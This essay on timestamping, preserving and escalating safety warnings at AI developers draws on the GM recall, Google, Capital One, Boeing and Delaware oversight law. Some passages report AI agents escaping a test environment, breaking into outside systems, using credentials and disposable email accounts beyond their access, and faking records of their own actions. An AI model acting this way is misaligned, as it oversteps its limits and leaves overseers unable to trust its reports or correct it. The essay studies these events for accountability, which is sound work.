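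Part 11 takes the same approach to drug and device records. The computer must automatically record when anyone creates, modifies or deletes a record, and a change must not hide the earlier content. The company must keep this audit trail for at least as long as the record, and the Food and Drug Administration may inspect and copy it.

Neither § 11.10 nor Rule 17a-4 requires a company to send hashes outside the company. Both rely on the company to run its own system honestly and on inspectors who can visit. Brokers and drug makers are used to such inspections, but AI developers mostly are not, so an outside timestamp would be more useful to them.

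### What a proved date leaves open

A timestamp shows that a document existed by a certain time and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the document is true. If Ruiz had miscounted and written two break-ins instead of seven, the chain would have preserved her mistake.

It is harder to prove that a log is complete than that its entries are unaltered. Consecutive numbers help, because a log that jumps from F-0146 to F-0148 is missing an entry. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) uses this method for records of an AI service. It combines the numbers with signed snapshots to reveal missing or altered records and any attempt to restore an older copy of the log. But a warning that someone gave by telephone and nobody logged leaves no gap in the numbers.

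Brömme warns that a compromised logging system could suppress a real message and record a harmless substitute, which would then get a valid timestamp. METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked some records of their own actions, so AI developers need to keep the log where their agents cannot access it.

Haber and Stornetta advise treating a timestamp only as evidence that a document has not been backdated. It can't show that someone delayed signing. If Marsh understood the finding on 3 November and signed on 9 November, her signature gets a genuine timestamp for 9 November. In many disputes about what leaders knew, the company wants a later date, and a timestamp on the leader's acknowledgement doesn't expose the delay.

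Ruiz should also get a timestamp when she sends the finding, because waiting until the case closes would leave no proof of when the delay began. If Marsh's acknowledgement includes the hash of the finding, she must have signed it after Ruiz wrote the finding, because nobody can calculate the hash of a document that does not yet exist. The two timestamps show that Ruiz had written the finding by 2 November and Marsh had acknowledged it by 9 November. To date either event more precisely, an investigator has to use phone records, calendars and witnesses.

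### Publishing a hash before the document

If a finding is too dangerous to publish right away, a company can publish the document's hash immediately and reveal the document later. Anyone can then check that the two match. Cryptographers call the published hash a commitment.

Anthropic has done this with security flaws. By April 2026, its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, many of them still unfixed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company was publishing hashes of the details for many of these flaws and would reveal the details once a fix was in place. Attackers learn nothing useful from the hashes, and Anthropic will be able to prove that it had the details in April.

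The company in the example could have published the hash of F-0147 on 2 November. It would first have needed to add a long random number to the document and keep a record of that number. A short form has few possible contents, so without the random number a competitor could hash every likely combination of result and severity until one matched.

Publishing a document's hash does not oblige a company to reveal the document. A company could also call a model safe in one report and dangerous in another, publish hashes of both, and later reveal whichever report suited it. Numbering the hashes and promising to reveal every document by a fixed date would prevent most of this. Leaving a sealed copy with an outside party would too, and the hash could still be checked if the company deleted the original.

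### Proposals for AI developers

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply these tools to AI, mostly to record what AI systems do. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the closest thing to a log of decisions, a prototype hash chain for events in a model's lifecycle. A checking program finds the first entry that does not match, and an auditor can list every approval to deploy a model in a given setting.

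Other designs are for agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) signs the full record of an agent's session, adds a trusted timestamp and puts it in a Merkle log. *Mandato* (2026) chains the decisions to allow or refuse an agent's actions. Its planned timestamps are "qualified", which means EU law would presume they are intact and a company's opponent would have to prove tampering. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) is meant to add less than a millisecond to each event, but it explicitly does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

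These would not show when anybody told an executive, and neither would the public records of agents' actions that Hugging Face's chief executive wants. Brömme's working paper, prompted by the Hugging Face intrusion, comes closer because it covers escalations, warnings and human decisions as well as agents' messages. The company would keep the documents and record their hashes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls. It would hash important events individually and immediately, and routine ones in batches.

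Brömme presents no test of the design. He also accepts that other timestamping services and logs could do the same job. The blockchain seems unnecessary for a developer's safety findings, because a regulator that received one hash a day by email would have almost the same protection. His more important point is that outsiders still have to trust the company if it has full control of the log.

Commitments could also strengthen the evidence field. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) suggests that developers commit publicly to facts about a model, such as its training data, and reveal them to a regulator later. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a similar fingerprint of a company's systems, so that auditors notice any changes. If F-0147 included a fingerprint of the new model, an auditor could check in December whether the model on sale was the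 one Ruiz had tested.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a system in which an AI auditor answers questions about a private set of files. The company signs a hash of the files before the audit, and the audit stops if any file fails to match. A regulator might use something similar to find out how many high-severity findings had waited more than five days for an acknowledgement, without reading any of them. The answer's accuracy would depend on how accurately the AI auditor read the files, and the answer would leave out any finding that the company had kept out of them.

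## Why warnings go unrecorded or the record cannot be used

Hashes and timestamps protect an entry only after someone has written it. Employees never write down many warnings, because they are afraid to or think nobody will listen. Others are written down but are later deleted, stay with the company's lawyers, or reach an executive along with hundreds of other messages.

### Fear of creating evidence

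General Motors (GM) took more than a decade to recall the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars with a faulty ignition switch. A heavy key ring or a jolt could turn the switch out of its "run" position while the car was moving. This stalled the engine, disabled the power steering and power brakes, and kept the airbags from inflating in a crash. GM at first linked 13 deaths to the switch, but its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

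In March 2014 GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. He told a Senate subcommittee that his team had interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents (Valukas, 2014, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*). The table combines his testimony with other accounts of his findings, including one in ACC Docket, a journal for company lawyers.

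| Date | What people at GM knew or did |
|---|---|
| 2002 | An engineer approves a switch far below GM's own specification |
| 2004–05 | Engineers know that the cars can stall while moving, but not that the airbags then fail |
| 28 February 2005 | GM warns dealers about the stalls and suggests that customers remove unneeded items from their key rings |
| 2006 | Company lawyers begin to see accidents and claims; the same engineer approves a stronger switch but keeps the old part number |
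| 2007 | Staff notice that airbags are failing to inflate in Cobalts; people outside GM connect this with the switch |
| 2011 | Staff see a pattern and suspect the switch; outside lawyers warn that GM could have to pay punitive damages |
| April 2013 | GM learns that an expert working for a victim's family has compared two switches and found that the design changed |
| December 2013 | Mary Barra, who becomes chief executive in January, learns of the problem |
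| 7 February 2014 | GM notifies the regulator and begins the recall |

Engineers knew about the stalls almost nine years before the recall, while Barra learned of them about two months before it. GM Authority (2014) quotes Valukas's conclusion that "nobody raised the problem to the highest levels of the company".

Much of the delay arose because the staff who studied the stalls did not understand how their own cars' airbags worked. They treated the switch as a matter of customer convenience and argued about whether a repair was worth the cost. According to *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), the two "best solutions" they presented to a committee in March 2005 left the switch itself unchanged. Poor records then prolonged the mistake. Because the part number stayed the same when the switch was later changed, investigators spent years wondering why airbag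 failures were so much rarer in newer cars. The engineer responsible also told them that he had not altered the switch.

Fear kept other information off the record. In 2008 GM trained some employees to avoid certain words in writing, which GM Authority calls "judgement words". The approved substitute for "defect" was "does not perform to design", a phrase that also appears in ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?*. The training had a sensible aim, since a lawyer can present an engineer's exaggeration as an admission of fault. But engineers who aren't allowed to write "defect" will struggle to make a defect clear to a busy manager.

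Some GM employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, a commentary by a safety consultancy, reports that Valukas called this belief an urban myth. Even so, many meetings left no clear record of who attended or what they decided.

Without those records, it is hard to establish what senior people knew. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that Valukas found top executives did not know about the switch until December 2013, but that the mother of one victim still doubted it. The World Socialist Web Site (2014), a party-political outlet, reports his finding that an earlier chief executive, Rick Wagoner, "may have viewed" a slide about the stalls in 2009, though Wagoner did not remember it. Minutes of the 2009 meeting might have shown whether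 anyone discussed the slide.

GM stressed that Valukas had found no conspiracy or cover-up, but lawyers for another victim's family said the documents showed one, ABA Journal reported. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, told Valukas that his report amounted to a "corporate defense". His independence was open to question because his law firm already worked for GM, according to Insurance Journal (2014). However, his findings were unflattering to GM, and 15 employees lost their jobs.

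In May 2014, under a consent order with NHTSA (2014), GM agreed to pay $35 million for failing to report the defect within five working days. It also owed $7,000 a day from 4 April until it supplied a written report the agency wanted. In September 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case, admitting that it had failed to disclose the defect from about spring 2012. Prosecutors charged no individuals. Avoiding notes did not protect the company, because investigators still had the emails, dealer bulletins and legal files.

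GM responded by appointing a vice-president for vehicle safety, adding 35 investigators and moving recall decisions to the highest level of the company (Automotive Fleet, 2014). It also created a programme called Speak Up For Safety. Five years later, recalls had been falling, but experts said it was too soon to draw conclusions (Autoblog, 2019).

An AI developer worried about careless wording should teach staff to separate what they saw from what they think it means. For example, "The agent used a password nobody gave it; I think it may do so again" is clear and fair to the company. Safety meetings also need short minutes that list who attended, which figures they had and what they decided. Lawyers can advise on the wording, but they should tell staff explicitly that nobody may discourage note-taking.

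### Deleted messages

People may write more freely in a chat that will soon be deleted. Google's internal chat software deleted many conversations after 24 hours unless an employee turned the history on. After the game maker Epic Games sued over Google's app store in 2020, Google left employees to decide which chats to keep.

In March 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had failed in its duty to preserve the chats and had intended to keep them out of the litigation. He later let jurors infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google, and they decided for Epic that December. Two other federal judges criticized Google but imposed no sanctions. Amit Mehta, who ruled against Google over search in August 2024, warned that a company that relies on employees to identify and preserve evidence does so at its own peril. Leonie Brinkema, who ruled against Google over advertising in April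 2025, wrote that its conduct might well deserve sanctions, but she did not need the missing chats to reach her decision.

In American civil cases, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a company should reasonably expect a lawsuit. If the company then loses electronic messages because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve them, and nobody can recover them, a court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to assume that the messages were damaging, require proof that the company intended to deprive its opponent of them.

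The duty to preserve records often starts after a safety warning has already been deleted. Suppose an engineer tells her manager in a chat on 1 June that an agent has reached the internet, and the software automatically deletes the chat the next day. On 20 July the company learns that the agent has attacked somebody. It must now keep the records it has, but the only record of her warning was deleted seven weeks earlier, probably without anyone breaking the law.

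In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division announced that the letters and legal demands they send to companies would explicitly say that the duty to preserve evidence covers workplace collaboration tools and disappearing messages. The agencies said this clarified existing duties and warned that violations could lead to obstruction charges. The announcement concerned their own investigations, so it does not require an AI developer to keep every chat about a test.

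A developer can solve most of the problem by setting a retention period for safety discussions before any dispute arises. It would keep chats about tests and alerts for, say, five years, and staff would copy any decision made by telephone or in a private message into the log within a day. Other chats could still be deleted on schedule.

Some records disappear outside the company. Investigators examined how OpenAI's agents got round access controls after one entered a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agents had created disposable email accounts that expired after 48 hours, which made some of the data unavailable, according to Information Age's *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing ‘sensitive’ safety data* (2026). The investigators therefore could not rule out that the agents had seen sensitive data.

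### Records that lawyers can withhold

Investigators may not be able to obtain a record even if it was preserved. Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers made to get legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that a company or its lawyers prepared because they expected litigation.

Privilege does not cover the underlying facts. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court protected what employees had told a company's lawyers but noted that the government could still question the employees about what happened. An executive who testifies therefore has to say when she learned that an AI agent had escaped, even if she told a lawyer first. But she may honestly have forgotten, and the lawyer's notes from the week of the escape could be the best evidence of the date.

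GM gave the people suing it Valukas's report and the documents he cited, but refused to hand over his team's interview notes and memos. Judge Jesse Furman agreed that these were protected, Courthouse News reported, partly because the interviewers had told employees that the conversations were confidential and would help GM get legal advice. The plaintiffs therefore couldn't use the notes and memos to check Valukas's conclusions about who knew what.

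Companies often have their lawyers hire the technical investigators after a security breach, hoping the same protection will apply. Capital One, an American bank, tried this in 2019 after an intruder took data on about 106 million people. Its law firm signed an agreement with the security company Mandiant, which investigated under the lawyers' direction and sent them its report.

In May 2020, a magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who were suing it, and a district judge upheld the order a month later. Mandiant already had a contract with the bank for almost identical work, and the bank had first paid Mandiant from a budget for business expenses. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. It could not show that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report if a lawsuit had been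 unlikely.

In its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI describes its outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, as "retained to assist counsel". This arrangement is common after a breach, and the wording does not establish why OpenAI chose it or whether the experts' documents are protected. A court following the Capital One ruling would ask whether OpenAI would have commissioned much the same work without a threat of litigation.

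The best remedy is to keep the factual record separate from the legal advice. Engineers would log what happened and who told whom as part of their normal work, and lawyers would analyze the company's liability separately. A court could probably obtain the log, but the company needs it anyway to prevent further incidents. Copying a lawyer on every message seldom creates privilege by itself, and it makes ordinary safety work look like something the company wants to hide.

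### Silence and retaliation

Much bad news never reaches a log or a lawyer because the employee who has it keeps quiet. Frances Milliken and two colleagues interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, and 85% recalled at least once feeling unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They mentioned fear of being seen as negative, or of damaging a relationship, more often than fear of punishment. Many thought speaking up would make no difference. The study was small and relied on people's memories, but it suggests that banning retaliation addresses only part of the problem.

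A reply from someone with power may do more to counter the feeling that warnings are futile. The monthly updates that California's SB 53 requires should help if they contain real answers. The two OpenAI employees who sent emails about monitoring were told that testing had to go ahead, and a reply like that probably won't help.

Managers should also expect well-run teams to report more warnings. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson found higher counts of drug errors in hospital units with better leadership, apparently because nurses there were more willing to admit mistakes. A developer that rewarded managers for few warnings could end up rewarding those whose staff were too afraid of them to report problems.

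OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He and Balesni had also led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should keep models' written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it.

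Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account. On 1 September a news site published details about the design of OpenAI's model Astra, and the company began investigating a leak. It suspected the three researchers of passing secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had helped METR with its review. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with him to disappear. The company dismissed all three a week later.

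OpenAI maintains that the three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Its research leaders wrote on 9 October that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in a public letter, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

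The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside OpenAI. Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal on readable reasoning with Greenblatt and removed company secrets first. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier and had opened one sensitive message by mistake. The spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Korbak wrote that "talking to METR was my job" and that OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, without identifying any message.

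There is too little public evidence to show which side is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, but it has not published what its investigation found. The deleted messages might have supported either side. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, and they do protect conversations if a phone is stolen, but they also deleted what could have been the best evidence in his defence.

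Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage other employees from speaking up. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. He is not a neutral witness, but at least some people at OpenAI have probably become more cautious.

A company can reduce this effect by giving a dismissed employee specific reasons in writing. If the employee has recently raised a safety concern, a board committee could review the evidence before the dismissal takes effect. Korbak also wants clear rules on how staff may talk to outside auditors, which would protect both secrets and employees.

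### Too much to read

A company can receive a warning on time and still overlook it among the many others it receives. In late 2013, thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target. Its security software had raised alerts on 30 November and 2 December, and a monitoring team in India had passed them to headquarters in Minneapolis, where staff decided that the alerts needed no immediate follow-up. Target later said that it logged a vast number of technical events every week. The date of receipt was clear, but it showed little about what the staff had understood.

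AI developers produce far more material than any executive can read. Information Age reports that the search for unauthorised activity by OpenAI's agents covers about 50 petabytes of data. The company uses AI systems to do the search because it would take people millennia. This costs more than $500,000 a day.

Summaries can keep specific concerns from reaching leaders. GM ran hundreds of safety investigations, but most safety reports to its board gave combined figures and rarely mentioned a specific concern. Even the executive committee that considered the ignition-switch recall in December 2013 did not see the number of deaths. According to Aerossurance, Valukas found that the committee therefore felt no urgency, and GM began the recall about six weeks later.

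An executive who gets 300 findings in a day and spends two minutes on each needs ten hours to read them. The log should show how many other items reached the executive that day, so an investigator can judge how much weight to give an acknowledgement. A better remedy is to send the executive only a handful of findings, each with the possible harm in its first sentence, and have a second team regularly check a sample of the rest. That team would sometimes find a serious one, and the log should record that too.

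### Whether dated records make people write less

All of these remedies depend on people continuing to write things down, and requiring them to record dates might make them stop. An engineer who knows that her note will start a deadline and could be used in court may call her manager instead. The company would then know less about its models than before, even though its log would look orderly.

There is good evidence that fear of litigation has this effect. GM's employees stopped taking notes simply because they believed lawyers wanted them to. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods drew on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for a 2023 article on data breaches. They found that lawyers trying to preserve privilege often limited who could see an investigator's findings and told investigators not to recommend improvements. Some wanted no written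 report at all. Rulings like the one against Capital One may have encouraged these practices, although they were meant to give victims more evidence.

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew reported this to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

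The aviation regulator started its voluntary reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA therefore took over what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, though the regulator may still record the violation if it learns of it from another source. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots with another violation in the past five years.

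NASA also gives pilots who file safety reports proof of the date. It stamps the part of the form with the pilot's name and returns it, so the pilot can show that the report was on time without NASA keeping the name in its database. An AI developer could similarly give an anonymous employee a timestamped receipt for a warning. She could choose to reveal it later if the company denied receiving the warning.

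A developer would also need to treat the sender and the recipient differently. It could promise not to punish an engineer for an honest warning, even one that revealed her own mistake, while holding an executive responsible for ignoring it. However, a company's promise does not bind a court. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to bar the use of a warning against its author, as aviation rules largely do, while still letting investigators use the date a leader received it.

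The aviation system shows that people will report mistakes in large numbers when they trust the recipient and have something to gain. It is weaker evidence that engineers would criticise their employer's products, since a pilot's report seldom threatens an airline's most valuable project. It also does not show whether executives would sign to confirm that they had received bad news. Abandoning dated records would not make staff candid, since GM's employees avoided taking notes even without such a system. The case for dating warnings is therefore strongest where the sender has real protection. If a developer offers none, some staff will probably give their warnings by phone to avoid leaving a record.

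## How dated records are used to hold leaders to account

Employees who avoid taking notes are right that outsiders may one day read what they write. After the Hugging Face intrusion, members of Congress, independent researchers and state lawyers tried to find out what people at OpenAI had known and when. Shareholders and injured people can ask the same question in court, where the answer may decide whether a director is at fault or how much a company has to pay.

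### Legislators

On 31 July 2026, ten days after OpenAI's announcement, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Sam Altman for a briefing. They wrote that they were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the agents' activity as it happened (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 28 other House members followed on 10 August with 23 questions, published by Representative Casar's office (2026). They asked when and how OpenAI first learned of the incident, and whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the risk. They also asked what rules governed when staff had to report such an incident to leadership, and whether staff had followed them.

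OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. Two days later Casar (2026) called the response "insufficient". He wrote that OpenAI had pointed him to a conference talk, its own blog post and reports by other organisations. He listed nine matters still unanswered, including how OpenAI had classified the danger of the models involved, and "on what date, by whom".

A full answer to that question could show when at least one senior person had considered how dangerous these models were. Casar's list does not mention earlier warnings or the rules on escalation, but he introduced it as a selection, so OpenAI may not have answered the questions about them either.

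In a letter of 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee "was informed about these breaches" (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He also asked whether the board or the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations, and requested answers by 24 September.

The public dates show only that the committee knew by 25 July. If its members first heard on 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face, they had no chance to prevent the break-in. If somebody told them about the message board in June, they could have asked for a pause and would share the blame for the restart in July.

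Blumenthal's wording makes a vague answer easy. "These breaches" could mean several events, so OpenAI could truthfully reply that the committee heard "in July". He could have listed each event and asked what day a named director first received written notice of it, who sent the notice and what it said.

His letter also includes a date that OpenAI had not published. Researchers who studied the German wiki, where agents left nearly 20,000 posts, suggested that OpenAI knew about it by June and took steps to cut off access. If they are right, someone at the company knew enough to act about two months before outsiders made the case public, though that person may not have told any leader.

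Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by 1 October. He also asked for a wide range of documents and complained that the company had "redacted many important details" from its report, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he called the leadership's decisions "reckless".

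That criticism assumes that leaders made the decisions. OpenAI has disclosed that its on-call staff saw no need to stop the run after the June alert, but not whether anyone senior agreed. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* identifies two questions that would help settle this: who authorised the July restart, and to whom, if anyone, staff escalated what they saw in late May.

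The documents Hawley wants may be more useful than the written answers, because an email has a date and a list of recipients, while lawyers may draft an answer months later. Hawley can also seek a subpoena through his subcommittee, an option Casar and Blumenthal don't have when they write on their own. Knowingly giving false information to a committee's investigation is a federal crime.

Apart from the reply to Casar, OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer to any of these letters by early December, though it may have answered some in private. Hawley said that Altman declined an invitation to the senator's hearing on 30 September (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

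| Question to OpenAI | Asked by | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did it first learn of the incident? | Casar | Staff saw agents online in late May; the company linked them to Hugging Face on 20 July | The day in May, and whom staff told |
| Had anyone warned it? | Casar | Press reports of employees' emails | Their dates and recipients |
| Did staff follow the rules on escalation? | Casar | OpenAI admits weaknesses and promises a new protocol | The old rules, and whether anyone broke them |
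| Who classified the models, and when? | Casar | No answer by 2 September, according to Casar | The name and the date |
| When did the board's committee hear? | Blumenthal | It had an oversight role by 25 July | The first briefing |
| What other incidents were there? | Casar and Blumenthal | OpenAI has described some | A complete list with dates |

Three House Democrats sent a broader request to the heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. They asked the companies to provide, by 2 October, a complete inventory of their models' attempts to get into outside systems, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti*. If the inventories dated each event, outsiders could compare the companies fairly instead of judging OpenAI most harshly because it has published the most.

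MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley has outlined legislation under which prosecutors could charge a company that knows its agents are capable of criminal conduct and fails to create reasonable safeguards. Prosecutors could then use a test result showing that a model can break into networks as evidence that the company knew of this ability from the day it had the result. This would give developers a strong reason to improve their safeguards, but also a reason to test less, unless the law punished companies for avoiding such knowledge.

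### Independent investigators

OpenAI gave three outside researchers more access than it gave Congress. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, describe six days of work at OpenAI's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to examine more data, as a reader of the paper pointed out on the forum LessWrong.

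Accounts differ on which period Wijk and colleagues could examine. On their first page, they give the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July, which is 18 days. But Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary the next day that OpenAI had defined the period as 7 to 13 July. Casar used the longer period in his letter. Blumenthal, relying on the New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had allowed data from only a single week.

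Both versions may be roughly right. The investigators wrote that they "focused mostly" on 7 to 13 July, according to a copy of their text in UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*. They probably had some data from the longer period and studied the final week closely.

The alert of 27 June and the security incident of 5 July fall within the longer period but outside the final week. The team's observation in late May falls outside both periods, as do the days around 20 July when Altman and the directors probably heard about the break-in. Casar also complained that the investigators could not look into the agents' use of message boards from May onwards.

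A longer period would not have been enough to establish what leaders knew. The three were studying the agents' behaviour, so they read the agents' messages and reasoning, not the executives' email. METR has since argued that a thorough investigation of such an incident needs interviews with staff, among other things, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. To find out who told whom, an investigator would also want the on-call tickets, the messages sent to a few named executives and the committee's minutes, which are probably far less material than the 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

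The investigation's limits came mainly from its questions and the dates it covered, rather than from redaction. Wijk and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. OpenAI had a reasonable case for a narrow first investigation, which gives the public some facts quickly. But a company that sets the dates can choose a period in which its leaders do not appear, even with no bad intention.

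### Shareholders

A company's directors owe their duties to the company, so a shareholder who thinks they breached those duties normally sues on the company's behalf. Any money recovered in such a suit, called a derivative suit, goes to the company. Anthropic, Alphabet and OpenAI's commercial arm are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines their directors' duties.

Since a 1996 ruling about the healthcare company Caremark, directors of Delaware companies have had a duty of oversight. They breach it if they make no real effort to set up a system for bringing serious risks to their attention, or if they have a system and consciously ignore its warnings. A shareholder who sues must show bad faith, which means that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Judges dismiss most of these claims early.

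*Marchand v. Barnhill* was a rare success, and it depended on board minutes. In 2015, ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries gave customers listeria, a bacterial infection. Three people died, and the company had to recall all its products. A shareholder used his right to inspect company records to obtain the minutes, which showed no regular discussion of food safety. The board had no food safety committee and no rule requiring managers to report on the subject. Managers had received worrying test results, but the minutes did not show that anyone had told the directors.

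Blue Bell replied that it had followed food-safety rules and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough to defeat the claim. Food safety was essential to a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to make a good-faith effort to set up a system to keep themselves informed about it. The ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether the directors had failed, because at that stage a court assumes the shareholder's allegations are true.

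Boeing's shareholders relied on the same reasoning after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people. They had obtained more than 630,000 pages of company records. According to their complaint, no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, and managers did not have to report on it regularly. The first crash was on 29 October 2018, and the board held its first call about it 25 days later, on 23 November. Directors did not have to join the call.

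In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed the claim against Boeing's directors to proceed on both grounds, the missing system and the ignored warning. The warning was the first crash, and the second crash followed in March 2019. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation or product safety and to appoint an ombudsman for some employees. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

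In January 2023 another Delaware judge extended the duty to officers. Shareholders of McDonald's alleged that its former head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge held that officers, like directors, must make a good-faith effort to gather information in their own area and must report red flags upwards. He dismissed the case that March, partly because the directors had responded once they knew of the problem, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

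Under the McDonald's ruling, a chief information security officer at an AI developer who learns that agents have repeatedly escaped a test environment would probably have to tell the chief executive or the board. The ruling applies to officers, so it gives no such duty to an on-call engineer. The leaders who handled OpenAI's July response would have the duty only if they were officers, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether they were.

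The oversight duty is easiest to enforce when a company has broken a law. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds over an attack in which hackers used the company's software to break into its customers' networks. The board had left cybersecurity to committees, which did not report to it for about two years. The judge thought this was poor practice, but he did not find bad faith, and the shareholders had not shown that the company broke any law. Until recently, AI developers could have made a similar argument about most safety findings, but that is harder now that California requires them to report certain incidents and share staff concerns with directors.

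### Why minutes matter more since 2025

Shareholders rarely have enough facts to bring an oversight claim unless they first inspect the company's records. Section 220 of Delaware's corporate law lets them do this if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. Courts used to order companies to hand over emails as well when the formal records did not cover the matter.

In March 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records, which now mainly covers a fixed list of documents. For a safety finding, the important ones are the minutes of the board and its committees, and any materials directors received in connection with an action they took. If a company has no minutes, a court can order a substitute. It can also order other specific records, but only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that the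 records are essential.

Companies had complained that shareholders were using Section 220 to get the documents of a full lawsuit before filing one. Boeing, for example, handed over 630,000 pages. The new limits make such requests cheaper to answer, but Boeing's shareholders would probably have received far less under them and might not have found enough to bring their case.

In the invented case of the AI agent and the password, the researcher emailed the chief executive on 12 March. A shareholder would normally have no right to see that email, or the record showing that the chief executive read it on 20 March. The shareholder could obtain the email if the chief executive had included it in the papers for a board meeting at which the directors voted to suspend the tests. If the directors had read it and done nothing, the company might argue that the email was not connected with any board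 action. Accepting that argument would hide the warnings that matter most, and courts may reject it.

A shareholder who gets past this stage and files a claim that survives a motion to dismiss can demand emails through ordinary discovery. The minutes therefore matter most at the beginning, because what they contain may determine whether anyone ever sees the emails.

After *Marchand*, short minutes are also risky for directors, because a judge may infer that what the minutes omit did not happen. A line such as "the committee discussed safety" offers a little protection and gives a reader almost no information. Minutes that record the identifier of each finding, the figures the directors had and what they asked for would better protect directors who did their work. They would also let a shareholder see when other directors had been told of a finding and did not act.

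### People who were harmed

Someone who sues a company for negligence must show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A company that knew of a danger will find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. For ordinary compensation, it may be enough that junior staff knew, because courts usually treat their knowledge as the company's.

Punitive damages, which punish a defendant, depend much more on what leaders knew. To win them in California, a victim must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes despicable conduct in wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. A company generally pays punitive damages for an employee's wrongdoing only if an officer, a director or a manager who sets company policy took part in it, authorised it or approved it afterwards.

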